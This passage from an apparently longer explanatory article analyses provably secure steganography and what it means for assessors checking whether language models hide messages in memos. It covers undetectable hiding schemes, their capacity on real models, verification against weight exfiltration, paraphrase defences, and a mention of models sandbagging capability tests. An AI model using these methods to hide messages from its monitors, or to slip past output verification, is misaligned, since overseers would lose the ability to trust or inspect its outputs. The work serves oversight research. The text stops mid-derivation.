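It may seem surprising that a sender can reject texts without changing how often they appear. Alice's choice between "begin" and "start" shows what happens. Suppose she wants to send a 1. The random function assigns a bit to each word, which gives four equally likely cases:

| Bit for "begin" | Bit for "start" | Chance that Alice sends "begin" | Chance that Bob reads 1 |
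|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.545 |

In two of the cases Alice's habits change, but the changes cancel out for anyone who doesn't know which case applies. They cancel only because the counter gives her a fresh assignment for every text. If she used the third assignment for every text and kept sending 1s, she would write "begin" 99% of the time, and the warden would eventually notice.

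In the original 2002 version of this construction, the sender kept drawing until a text gave the right bit, up to a limit set by the key length. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) report in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that the analysis was flawed and that Hopper and colleagues corrected the construction in their full version. In the table's example, many draws would break the cancellation. Alice would almost always send "begin" in the third case and "start" in the fourth, so the average probability of "begin" would be (0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.7 instead of 0.9. Drawing "begin" again doesn't produce a new random bit, because the function always gives the same text the same bit. Dedić and colleagues prove that repeated drawing is still safe if the cover distribution has enough min-entropy to make repeats very rare.

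### Turning an inspector into a code-breaker

A real sender uses the pseudorandom function F, not a truly random one, so the stegotexts may differ slightly from covertexts. The remaining step is to show that no efficient inspector can exploit the difference. Suppose somebody had an inspector with an advantage of 0.1. We could use it to build a test that tells F from a random function:

1. The test receives a function g, which is either F with an unknown key or a random function.
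2. It starts the inspector. Whenever the inspector submits a message, the test carries out the two-draw procedure with g in place of F and hands back the result.
3. If the inspector declares that it is seeing stegotexts, the test answers "F". Otherwise it answers "random".

When g is F, the inspector sees genuine stegotexts. When g is random, it sees texts with exactly the cover distribution, as the calculation above showed. The test therefore answers "F" in each case exactly as often as the inspector declares "stegotexts", and it has the same advantage of 0.1. No efficient test can do that well against a pseudorandom function, so the inspector can't exist. In general,

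inspector's advantage ≤ best advantage at telling F from a random function

The test takes only slightly longer than the inspector, because it only adds the work of producing the texts. So if no test running for a year can tell F from a random function with an advantage above 2^-40, then no inspector running for slightly less than a year can have an advantage above 2^-40 either.

The argument does not depend on how the inspector works, so it applies equally to a panel of linguists, a classifier trained on a billion stegotexts made with other keys, and a detector nobody has invented yet. It also covers a committee of fifty inspectors, because the committee is itself an inspector. Anyone who claims that a detector catches all hidden messages is therefore also claiming to have broken the pseudorandom function, unless one of the theorem's conditions fails.

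### How reliably the reader gets the bit

A method that nobody can detect is of no use to the sender unless the reader can recover the message. In the two-draw construction, the first draw gives the right bit half the time. When it doesn't, the second draw can help only if it is a different text, and it then gives the right bit half the time:

P(right bit) = ½ + ¼ × P(the two draws differ)

Alice's two draws differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives the 0.545 in the table. Two whole memos with 400 bits of min-entropy would almost never be identical, so the reader would get the right bit about three times in four.

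The sender can improve on this by sending the same bit many times and letting the reader take the majority. If each of n copies is independently right with probability ½ + g, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2ng²), by Hoeffding's bound on sums of independent random quantities. For 100 copies with g = ¼, this bound is e^(−12.5), or about four in a million.

Sending one bit takes a hundred memos when the sender treats each memo as a single text, but the sender can treat each token separately instead. Suppose the memo's 400 bits of min-entropy were spread evenly, with one bit at every token. Two draws of the same token would then coincide at most half the time, so each token would carry the right bit with probability at least ½ + ⅛. With n = 400 and g = ⅛, Hoeffding's bound is again e^-12.5, so one memo would be enough to carry one bit as reliably as the hundred memos did.

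For longer messages, error-correcting codes require far fewer texts than repetition. Dedić and colleagues put the overhead at about five texts per hidden bit, provided that two draws are rarely the same.

### The conditions

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Shared key: the sender and the reader have a secret key that the inspector lacks. They also keep the same counter, though Hopper and colleagues give a variant that works without one.
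- Min-entropy: there is some fixed number of consecutive texts that always contains at least a fixed amount of min-entropy, whatever came before.
- Sampling: the sender can draw texts from the cover distribution, given everything sent so far. It doesn't need to know their probabilities.
- A perfect sampler: the draws are independent, and the sender can return to the same point in the conversation and draw again.
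- An efficient inspector: the inspector's running time is polynomial in the length of the key, and the pseudorandom function stays secure even against someone who can sample covertexts.

The theorem doesn't cover rewriters, whom Hopper and colleagues treat in a separate one.

Reliability depends on min-entropy, but secrecy doesn't, because the calculation that gave ½P(d) + ½P(d) didn't use it. If the context allows only one possible memo, both draws produce that memo, so the sender remains undetectable but conveys nothing. An assessor who forces the system to write very predictable text therefore reduces how many hidden messages get through, but doesn't make them easier to detect.

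The requirement that the sampler be perfect is the condition most likely to fail. Hopper and colleagues call the sampler the weakest point of all their constructions and warn that their security proofs hold only if it is perfect. For example, a person asked to write the same sentence twice remembers the first attempt, so the two versions are not independent draws, and a real warden could use this to detect hidden messages.

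A sampler can also make independent draws from a slightly wrong distribution. The calculation then shows that stegotexts have exactly the sampler's distribution rather than an honest writer's. An inspector might notice the difference, but the same difference would be there if the system hid nothing and always sent its first draw. A flag would then be evidence that the system writes unlike the baseline, which the assessor may well want to know, but not evidence of a hidden message.

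### Whether one-way functions are necessary

Given the other conditions, one-way functions are enough to make hidden messages undetectable. Hopper and colleagues also argue that undetectable hidden messages require one-way functions. If they are right and one-way functions don't exist, then for each hiding method, some efficient inspector could detect its messages.

Their argument compares two uncertainties. Suppose that an undetectable method uses a 128-bit key, and that the sender hides a random message of 128² = 16,384 bits. Now consider two pairs:

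- a stegotext together with the message it carries
- a covertext together with an unrelated random message of the same length

An efficient inspector can't tell these pairs apart, since undetectability holds even for an inspector who knows the message. But their Shannon entropies are very different. The unrelated message has 16,384 bits of entropy given the covertext, while the hidden message has only about 128 bits given the stegotext, because only the key is needed to recover it. A known theorem turns any two efficiently produced distributions that look alike but differ in entropy into a pseudorandom generator, which in turn gives a one-way function. (If the covertext and stegotext themselves differ in entropy, the theorem applies to them directly.) The conclusion holds "relative to a channel oracle", meaning that the one-way function may call the sampler of covertexts.

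*Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) disputes the converse, that secure steganography requires one-way functions. It presents a method that is secure for any cover distribution and relies on no unproven assumption. The two results are compatible because the argument from entropy assumes an efficient sender, while this method's running time grows faster than any polynomial. *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography* (Berndt, 2017) explains that the 2002 definition allows such a method because it requires the inspector to be efficient but not the sender.

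*Hard Communication Channels for Steganography* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) shows that requiring an efficient sender doesn't restore the equivalence in general, because whether it holds depends on the cover distribution. The paper's main example is a channel on which every innocent text is a random message with a valid digital signature. The sender can collect signed messages from the sampler but doesn't have the signing key. To hide many bits in each text, it would have to forge signatures on messages the sampler never supplied. If one-way functions exist, so do secure signatures, which nobody can forge efficiently. Efficient hiding at a high rate on this channel would therefore prove that one-way functions do not exist. On other channels, such as one that carries uniformly random strings, efficient hiding at a high rate is possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

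None of this helps the inspector. Berndt and Liśkiewicz accept that if one-way functions exist, every cover distribution with enough min-entropy allows efficient, undetectable hiding at a low rate, with the number of hidden bits per text growing with the logarithm of the key length. They reject the claim that hidden messages would necessarily become detectable if one-way functions did not exist.

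The converse is simpler and more useful to an assessor. A system can hide messages undetectably without outside help only if it can also write convincing innocent memos. Given a random key and a random message, such a system produces a text that no efficient test can tell from a covertext. Hopper and colleagues conclude that an undetectable hiding method always contains a good sampler. But the ability to write convincing memos is also what makes a system worth using, so this condition doesn't rule out the systems people want to use.

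### The cost of sampling

Hopper and colleagues extend their method to hide n bits in one text by using a keyed function with n output bits and drawing texts until the function's output matches the bits to be hidden. Each draw succeeds with probability 2^-n, so the sender needs about 2^n draws on average, which is about a thousand for ten bits and a million for twenty.

Dedić and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if the cover distribution is a black box, meaning that the sender can draw from it and knows its min-entropy but nothing else about it. A method that is nearly perfectly secure and reliable needs on average at least about 2^n / (2e) draws to hide n bits in a text, where e ≈ 2.718. For twenty bits, that is roughly 190,000 draws.

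Most of the proof is counting. Suppose the sender wants to hide 100 bits in ten texts, ten bits in each, and sends only texts it has drawn. Every sequence of ten texts decodes to one message, so the sender can send at most as many different messages as it can assemble sequences. With N draws in total, it can assemble at most (N choose 10) sequences, which is less than (Ne/10)^10. There are 2^100 possible messages. If the sender makes about 1,880 draws, or 188 per text, (Ne/10)^10 is about a thousandth of 2^100, so the sender has a suitable sequence for fewer than one message in a thousand.

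The sender might try to save effort by composing texts instead of drawing them from the cover distribution. To deal with this case, Dedić and colleagues construct cover distributions in which only some of the possible texts ever occur, and the sender can't predict which. If half of the possible texts occur, a text the sender made up has at most an even chance of being one that does. An inspector who knows the distribution flags any text that never occurs in it.

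A system can still hide a long message by spreading it across many texts. The number of samples the sender must draw rises exponentially with the number of bits in each text, but only in proportion to the number of texts. For example, a sender who treats a memo as one text needs about a million complete drafts to hide twenty bits in it. If the sender instead treats each of a hundred sentences as a separate text and tries to hide one bit in each, it draws at most 200 sentences.

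The theorem covers only inspectors who see the text, so an assessor who controls the machine could still look for a million discarded drafts. But the absence of drafts would prove little, because the lower bound applies only to black-box methods. Dedić and colleagues point out that large improvements must come from knowing more about the cover distribution, and a language model provides much more of that information by computing the probability of every possible next token.

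### What a passed inspection means

Suppose that the assessor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a given memo carries a hidden message. The inspector flags 1% of covertexts, and its advantage against the system's hiding method is at most 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. The figure of 2^-40 is an assumption about the strength of the pseudorandom function, which nobody has proved. If it holds, the inspector also flags 1% of stegotexts, give or take one in a trillion. For 10,000 memos, the expected results are:

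| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertexts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Stegotexts | 1 | 99 | 100 |

Of the 9,900 memos that pass, 99 carry hidden messages, which is still 1 in 100. Passing the inspection changes the exact probability by less than 10^-14. One of the 100 flagged memos is a stegotext, which is the same rate, so a flag is no useful evidence of a hidden message either. Making the inspector stricter doesn't help, because an inspector that flagged half of all covertexts would flag half of all stegotexts too.

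These figures apply to a sender who uses an undetectable method. The theorem proves that such methods exist under the stated conditions, so no efficient inspection of the text can rule out all hidden messages. It doesn't show that any particular system hides anything. To use such a method, a system would need a key shared with some reader, a reason to hide messages, and the ability to carry out the method accurately.

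The theorem also does not protect senders who use cruder methods, some of which fail because they try to hide too much. Hopper and colleagues prove that an inspector can catch a black-box method that reliably hides more bits than the text's min-entropy. The accounts system that replies "No problems found" half the time has a min-entropy of one bit. If it tries to hide two bits in every reply, there are four possible messages, and for any given key "No problems found" can stand for only one of them. If the four messages are equally likely, the system can give that reply at most a quarter of the time. An inspector who flags every reply except "No problems found" then flags at least 75% of stegotexts and 50% of covertexts, an advantage of at least 0.25.

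An assessor usually doesn't know which kind of sender to expect. Suppose the 1 in 100 suspicion is split evenly between crude methods, which the inspector catches 99% of the time, and undetectable ones, which it flags no more often than covertexts. After a pass, the probability of a crude hidden message falls from 0.5% to about 0.005%, while the probability of an undetectable one stays at about 0.5%. The total suspicion roughly halves, and further inspection can reduce almost none of what remains. The value of a pass therefore depends on whether the system could use an undetectable method, which can't be determined from the inspector's record against crude ones.

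## Checking whether the theorem's conditions hold for a language model

Hopper and colleagues' theorem requires a sender with a key, innocent text with enough min-entropy, and a perfect sampler of that text. The sampler used to be the hardest condition to meet, because human writers don't produce independent drafts.

At each step, a language model's neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A short program, the sampler, then draws one token at random with those probabilities. If the assessor accepts an honest copy of the model as the baseline, which is a difficult choice, these probabilities are the cover distribution. The sender can also return to the same point and draw again, because the earlier draw doesn't affect the network. Apart from small rounding differences, the theorem's condition that the sampler be perfect holds almost by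 definition.

### Probabilities instead of samples

Dedić and colleagues' lower bound, roughly 190,000 draws to hide twenty bits in one text, applies to a sender who can only draw samples. A sender who knows the probabilities can calculate which token to send. Suppose four next tokens are equally likely. The sender can use the key to assign them 00, 01, 10 and 11, then immediately pick the token that matches the next two bits of the message. A sender who could only sample would need four draws on average to get that token. Real probabilities are rarely so even, and research since 2021 has mostly been about handling uneven ones without distorting them or wasting entropy.

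*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses Shannon's source coding theorem to show that the entropy of a text limits the length of the message it can hide. Suppose a reader with the key can always recover a random message of ℓ bits from the text. For that reader, the text is a complete description of the message. Shannon proved that ideal compression can shorten texts with entropy H to about H bits on average, and that no description of a random ℓ-bit message can average fewer than ℓ bits. So ℓ can't be larger than H, give or take the rounding to a whole bit.

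Language-model schemes have approached this ceiling quickly. Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, was the first practical one with a security proof, according to Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. Two more followed in 2023: iMEC, which pairs messages with texts by a technique called minimum-entropy coupling, and Discop. SparSamp came in 2025. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, compared all four with their own scheme by hiding random 128-bit messages in text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Where a scheme has two variants, the table gives the one with the higher capacity:

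| Scheme | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Average relative entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 4.77 | 82% | 0.041 bits |
| iMEC | 4.16 | 71% | 0 |
| Discop | 5.58 | 95% | 0 |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 97% | 0 |
| Yan and Murawaki's scheme | 5.93 | 99.98% | 0 |

The last column gives Cachin's measure of how far stegotexts depart from covertexts. A zero means that each token has exactly the model's distribution, apart from the usual reliance on pseudorandom numbers. Researchers disagree about Meteor. Pang and Bai call it computationally secure, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the schemes that alter the model's distribution. If the table's 0.041 bits per token persisted through a 400-token memo, the total would be about 16 bits, too large for Cachin's bound to give the sender useful protection.

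Yan and Murawaki tested their own scheme against its competitors, and they say their evidence for near-complete use of the entropy is experimental, not a rigorous proof. For some longer messages they measured slightly over 100% use, so the last fraction of a percent doesn't mean much. Pang and Bai claim to prove that their 2026 scheme can approach the entropy limit. Even if both papers are a little optimistic, the remaining gap is too small to matter to an assessor.

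Yan and Murawaki also asked three people to pick out the stegotexts from an equal mixture of stegotexts and covertexts. Their accuracy was between 46.6% and 50.6%, depending on the model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Trained classifiers did no better. These results follow from the security proof, so the tests mainly check that the software meets the proof's assumptions.

Hiding a 128-bit message took less than a tenth of a second and left no discarded drafts for an assessor to find.

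Newer models, however, leave less room for a hidden message than GPT-2 because their text is more predictable. GPT-2's text had nearly six bits of entropy per token, while Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, report 0.91 to 1.05 bits for Mistral. At that rate, a 400-token memo would have roughly 360 to 420 bits of entropy, close to the figure for the example memo. That is still enough to hide about fifty characters of plain text or about three 128-bit keys.

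Many companies let customers see a model's text but not its probabilities, which also does little to prevent hidden messages. Pang and Bai's 2025 scheme needs only a service that accepts a seed, the starting number for the sampler's random choices, and they report capacity comparable to that of schemes that use the full distribution. This doesn't contradict Dedić and colleagues' result, because a scheme that treats each token as a separate text never has to hide many bits in any one token.

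### Different hardware

Most of these schemes require the reader to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly, but computers often get results that differ in the last digits. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders. People often take this as reassurance that the schemes are too fragile to work outside a laboratory.

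*STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested two exact schemes, Discop and an older one based on arithmetic coding, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from three families. Both schemes decoded every message when the reader repeated the sender's computation on the same type of GPU, but none when the sender used an NVIDIA H100 and the reader an A6000.

The two GPUs' token distributions differed by only 0.8 to 1.4% in total variation, which is the largest advantage any inspector could have in telling them apart from a single token. But an exact decoder uses the result of each step in the next, so one error corrupts everything after it. Even with the same model on the same GPU, arithmetic coding went wrong after five to seven bits when the reader processed the whole text in one pass instead of token by token.

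This is good evidence that exact schemes are brittle, but a poor basis for a certificate. Two parties who expect the problem can both use double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about twice as many digits. In Fleshman's tests, this change let readers decode every arithmetic-coding message, even across the two GPU types, although he tested it only on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The disadvantage for the sender is that an inspector with enough text can distinguish double-precision output from ordinary output. Fleshman also reports a provably secure scheme that tolerates differences in hardware, precision and even model family. In his tests, every message sent with that scheme was decoded.

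Hopper and colleagues' original construction never had this weakness. Its reader applies the keyed function F to the text and doesn't need the model's probabilities at all. In the earlier example, each token carried the right bit with probability 5/8. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the most that an ideal error-correcting code could extract:

1 − h(5/8) ≈ 0.046 bits per token, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

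That is about 18 bits over 400 tokens, far less than the newer schemes achieve but enough to convey a simple fact. An assessor who relies on mismatched hardware therefore assumes that the system uses one of the fragile methods.

### A hidden signal in ordinary use

Many people have already read text with a hidden signal in it. SynthID-Text is a watermark that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models. It changes only how the sampler chooses among the likely tokens, and leaves the network itself unchanged. The sampler's choice depends on a key and the few preceding tokens, so a detector with the key can later find the pattern.

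*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% between the two groups and their thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both within the range of chance. Google released the code the same year.

The result is consistent with the argument that readers without the key can't respond to a signal they can't detect. But it is a weak test of undetectability, because the users were judging whether the answers were helpful and had no reason to look for a watermark.

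SynthID-Text's guarantee is also weaker than the one Christ and colleagues prove for their watermark. In the form its designers call non-distortionary, a single response, averaged over all possible keys, has the same distribution as an unmarked one. The guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrarily many responses made with one key. When the same few tokens recur in a new response, the sampler gets the same keyed numbers and favors the same next tokens. An inspector could therefore ask one question thousands of times and look for answers that vary too little. Christ and colleagues' definition allows the inspector to send many such prompts.

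### Who chooses the tokens

SynthID-Text and the schemes in the table all work by controlling the sampler. The sender in the theorem is also a program that chooses the tokens. In an AI system, the sender could be either the sampler or the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. If someone has tampered with the sampler, the theorem applies directly. But a laboratory that worries about what its model learned in training suspects the weights, which don't choose the tokens.

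They do shape the distribution, though. Suppose the weights want to send a random bit M through the choice of "begin" or "start". For a 1 they give "begin" a probability of 0.9, and for a 0 they give it 0.1. A trusted sampler then draws the word T. The information that gets through is

H(T) − H(T | M)

H(T) is the entropy of the word to someone who doesn't know the bit, and H(T | M) is its entropy to someone who does. Each word appears half the time overall, so H(T) is 1 bit. Given M, the two words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so H(T | M) is about 0.47 bits. The word therefore conveys about 0.53 bits of information about M. If the weights use 0.999 instead of 0.9, it conveys about 0.99 bits. A trusted sampler thus adds noise to the weights' messages, but the weights can reduce that noise by making the probabilities more extreme.

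However, extreme probabilities may reveal that a model is hiding messages. In the text, "begin" and "start" appear equally often, as they would in honest writing, but an assessor who controls the sampler can also record the probabilities, and would see 0.9 or 0.1 where an honest model might have given 0.5. The theorem covers only the text, so it doesn't protect a sender from this inspection. The assessor would still need to know how confident an honest model should be at that point, and models are often very confident for reasons unrelated to hidden messages.

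The network would also have to hide the message using only its own weights, with no separate program to help. To make the message undetectable in the text, it would need a key and a way to compute apparently random choices from it. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that the models tested mostly failed to hide short messages from a monitor unaided but could succeed with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a code agreed in advance. A certificate that relied on this inability would need new tests for every new model, and a model could conceal its ability by failing them on purpose.

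### Recomputing the memo

An assessor who wants to rule out a dishonest sampler needs more than a promise that the code is sound. Rinberg and colleagues studied a closely related threat, in which an intruder takes over a company's inference server (the machine that runs the model for customers) to steal the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers.

Their defence relies on the fact that a sampler's random numbers come from a seed. Given the prompt, the weights, the settings and the seed, there is, rounding aside, exactly one prescribed token at each position. If a trusted party fixes the seed, a sampler that sends any other token leaves evidence of it. The system works as follows:

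1. A gateway between the server and its customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, with the version of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random and recomputes them with trusted copies of the model and code.
3. Security staff investigate any answer that differs from the recomputation by more than honest errors would explain.

The verification server processes the finished answer in a single pass and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position, given the tokens that actually came before. If it generated the answer again instead, the two versions would diverge after one different token. The single pass is also several times faster than generating the answer.

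Random checks are enough for a busy service. If 1% of its answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The assessor has few enough memos to check them all and can hold each one back until it passes.

Rinberg and colleagues state the scheme's assumptions. The verification server must run its code faithfully and must not leak information itself. The log must be complete and safe from tampering. The attacker must have no other channel, such as the timing of answers, and must be unable to predict which answers will be checked. The attacker must also have no influence over the seed. For example, a server that could try 16 seeds and choose which of the resulting answers to send would convey up to four bits, and every token would still match its recorded seed.

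The resulting limit is a capacity claim, so it holds for any method and any key. If the check accepts a set of tokens A_t at position t, then

hidden bits per answer ≤ Σ log₂ |A_t|

The sum is zero when exactly one token is acceptable at every position. Rinberg and colleagues report that, in experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 10^-2 in the abstract and 10^-2 per cent in the introduction. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who also controls the prompts can double the leak, which cuts the slowdown to about 100-fold.

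### The slack left by rounding

The same rounding differences that made Fleshman's exact decoders fail keep the limit above zero. When two tokens are almost tied, the verification server may calculate that the seed gives one token when an honest server sent the other. The check has to accept both, so a dishonest sampler can send a bit by choosing between them.

Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left more than one acceptable next token at about 2% of positions. A 400-token memo has about eight such positions, so it can carry about eight hidden bits if there are two acceptable tokens at each. They call this a very simplified picture because an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

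*DiFR* (2025) describes the checker's task as deciding whether harmless numerical noise explains every discrepancy or the server departed from its specification. A single mismatch isn't enough to decide. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, recomputed honest answers from four models and found mismatches at 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one, so a checker that rejected every memo with a mismatch would reject a large share of honest ones.

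They therefore add up evidence over many answers with a method that works like a series of bets. The checker starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a suspicious kind and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the checker fixes before seeing the answer. If the server is honest, A averages no more than q, so the factor averages no more than 1 and the checker can't expect to win. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the checking goes on. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven of these bets at once, for different kinds of mismatch, and raise the alarm when the average score reaches 200. They allow another 0.5% for the chance that some q is too low, which brings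 the total risk of a false alarm to 1%.

In every simulated run, this method caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because it could deviate only at near-ties, where honest servers often deviate too. On Qwen3-32B, the method always detected such an attacker at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it raised no alarm in 250 answers even at 0.030 bits per token.

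At that rate, a 400-token memo carries about 12 hidden bits, and 11 memos carry a 128-bit key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow the theft of a whole model but don't prevent the theft of small secrets. A 200-fold slowdown greatly helps a company that guards a terabyte of weights, but does little for an assessor who worries about a one-bit message.

The assessor may be able to avoid the slack altogether. It exists because a fast, untrusted server generates the answer and a different computer checks it. Companies need that arrangement to serve millions of customers, but a laboratory that wants a few memos a day could run the weights on a slow, trusted machine and release its output. There would then be no untrusted sampler to check. The weights are only numbers that the trusted code multiplies and adds, so they can't replace the sampler unless the code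 has an exploitable flaw.

### Why the weights remain under suspicion

Recomputation shows that a memo came from particular weights, but not whether a model with those weights hides messages. The specification in *DiFR* includes the weights. If they have learned the earlier code of "shipment" and "delivery", the trusted copy chooses the same word and the check finds no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they note in a footnote that their scheme doesn't defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Checking against a different, trusted model wouldn't solve the problem, because even two models that hide nothing often choose different words, so nearly every memo would fail.

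The weights can encode a hidden message in the memo even when the seed is fixed. A fixed seed makes the memo predictable only to someone who has the weights, the seed and the prompt. Such a person could work out the memo in advance, apart from rounding, and would learn nothing from it. The usual reader hasn't seen the prompt, which might contain a company's confidential accounts, and the memo's wording can reveal information about those accounts to a reader who has the key.

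A fixed seed can even help that reader. In the example with "begin" and "start", suppose the sampler turns the seed into a number u between 0 and 1 and writes "begin" if u is below the probability the weights give that word. 80% of the time, u is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the word is "begin" when M is 1 and "start" when M is 0, so a reader who knows u learns the bit for certain. Outside that range, the word is the same for both values of M and reveals nothing. The reader therefore gets 0.8 bits per choice, compared with 0.53 for a reader who doesn't know u. So the assessor should keep the seeds secret from the memos' readers, even after the memos have gone out.

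## Rewriting the text: what paraphrase removes

The theorem that inspectors cannot detect a hidden message assumes that the text reaches the reader unchanged, so it does not protect the sender from someone who rewrites it. For example, if the system signals by choosing between "shipment" and "delivery", anyone who picks one of the two words at random before the memo goes out erases the signal.

A rewriter with complete freedom could stop all hidden messages by replacing every memo with an unrelated covertext, but the system would then be useless. The assessor needs to know how much of a hidden message can survive when the rewriter must preserve the useful part of the memo.

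### How much the rewriter may change

Hopper and colleagues describe the rewriter's limits with a relation R, a set of pairs of texts. The rewriter may replace the text x with the text y only if the pair (x, y) is in R. For example, R might permit changes to at most 10% of the characters, or only changes that preserve the meaning. The rewriter handles each text separately, so it can't drop texts or change their order.

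A single number, δ, measures how much power this gives the rewriter. Pick a text y and add up the probabilities of all the covertexts that the rewriter may replace by y. Then choose the y for which the total is largest:

δ = the largest value, over all y, of Σ P(x), where the sum covers every x that R lets the rewriter replace by y

If δ = 1, some text y can replace anything the system might innocently write. The rewriter sends y every time, so the reader learns nothing from it. For example, a censor could be allowed to replace any letter with a printed card saying "I am well."

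Hopper and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sender can get undetectable hidden messages past the rewriter if δ stays below some fixed number less than 1 throughout the conversation.

### How a message survives

To sketch the proof, suppose that Alice and Bob's key lets them both generate the same two secret letters, letter 0 and letter 1, each drawn independently from the cover distribution. To send a bit, Alice posts the matching letter. The rewriter changes it as R allows, and Bob checks which of his two letters could have been rewritten into the one he received.

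The letter that Alice posted always passes this check. The other letter can pass only by accident, and the chance of that is at most δ because the rewriter has never seen it and can't steer towards it. If Alice sends the same bit n times with fresh letters, Bob is left in doubt only if the unposted letter passes every time. The chance of that is at most δ^n, which is about one in a million when δ = ½ and n = 20.

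The hidden message remains undetectable because every letter Alice posts is an ordinary draw from the cover distribution. The key only makes her random choices repeatable, so the security argument for the two-draw method applies here too.

To send b bits at once, Alice and Bob generate 2^b secret letters instead of two. If they use ℓ texts for each message, the chance that any wrong letter passes is at most 2^b × δ^ℓ. This is small when b is somewhat less than ℓ × log₂(1/δ), so the rate can approach log₂(1/δ) hidden bits per text. Checking every letter would take Bob too long when b is large, but Hopper and colleagues give another construction that reaches nearly the same rate and lets Bob read the message efficiently.

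The proof makes these assumptions:

- Shared key: the sender and the reader have a secret key and keep the same counter.
- Common sampler: both can run the same sampler and get the same text from the same random numbers.
- Known rules: both know a relation that covers everything the rewriter may do, and they can check efficiently whether a given pair of texts satisfies it. The δ of this relation must also be below 1. They don't need to know the rewriter's strategy.

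The common sampler is a much stronger requirement than any in the theorem about inspectors, which didn't require the reader to sample at all. With a language model, the reader would need the model and the prompt, and someone who hasn't seen the company's accounts doesn't have the prompt. Hopper and colleagues call the construction "most likely impractical" and offer it as a proof of what is possible. An assessor can't infer much safety from its impracticality, because other methods may work under weaker requirements.

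### Meaning as what remains

Now let R permit any change that keeps the meaning. The covertexts that could become y are then exactly those that mean the same as y, so δ is the total probability of the likeliest meaning. For the example memo, this is 2^-20:

| What the rewriter may change | δ | log₂(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^-400 | 400 bits |
| Anything except the meaning | 2^-20 | 20 bits |
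| Anything | 1 | 0 bits |

Paraphrasing therefore reduces the number of hidden bits the sender can count on getting through from 400 to 20. The remaining 20 bits are in what the memo says, such as which cause of the delay it mentions or whether it recommends waiting or finding another supplier. Removing them would change the advice.

Twenty bits are enough to do harm. A sender could hide ten bits in one memo, which could single out one customer from a list of a thousand. The reader would have 1,024 candidates to check, and the chance that a wrong one passes is below 2^10 × 2^-20, or about one in a thousand.

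How much a sender can hide in the meaning of a text depends on the request. If a prompt has one right answer, nearly all honest memos have the same meaning, δ is close to 1, and paraphrase removes almost everything hidden. An open request, such as "What should worry us about this supplier?", has many honest answers, and a sender can hide information by choosing among them.

### The most that could get through

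The theorem guarantees 20 bits to a sender who meets its conditions. To certify a limit, an assessor needs to know the most any sender could get through, which may be more than 20 bits.

Hopper and colleagues prove an upper bound, but only for universal methods, which have to work on every suitable cover distribution. If such a method tries to send noticeably more than log₂(1/δ) bits per text, there is some cover distribution and some R on which it usually fails. Their example is a channel of random bit strings in which the rewriter may flip a limited number of bits. The rewriter picks at random among the strings it may send, which turns the channel into a noisy line with a capacity of exactly log₂(1/δ) bits per string. With 100-bit strings and up to ten flips, δ is about 2^-56, so about 56 hidden bits per string can get through.

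The bound doesn't apply to every channel. The accounts system described earlier returns "No problems found" half the time and otherwise returns one of 2^20 equally likely reports. If each of these has a different meaning, then δ = ½ and the guarantee is one bit per reply. But the Shannon entropy of a reply is 11 bits, and a sender who knows the probabilities can hide close to that many bits on average. A perfect paraphraser wouldn't remove any of these bits, because it would preserve the meaning of each reply.

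If the rewriter keeps only the meaning and the sender is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, we can derive a limit that holds for every channel. Let M be the hidden message, G the meaning of the system's memo, and T′ the rewritten memo.

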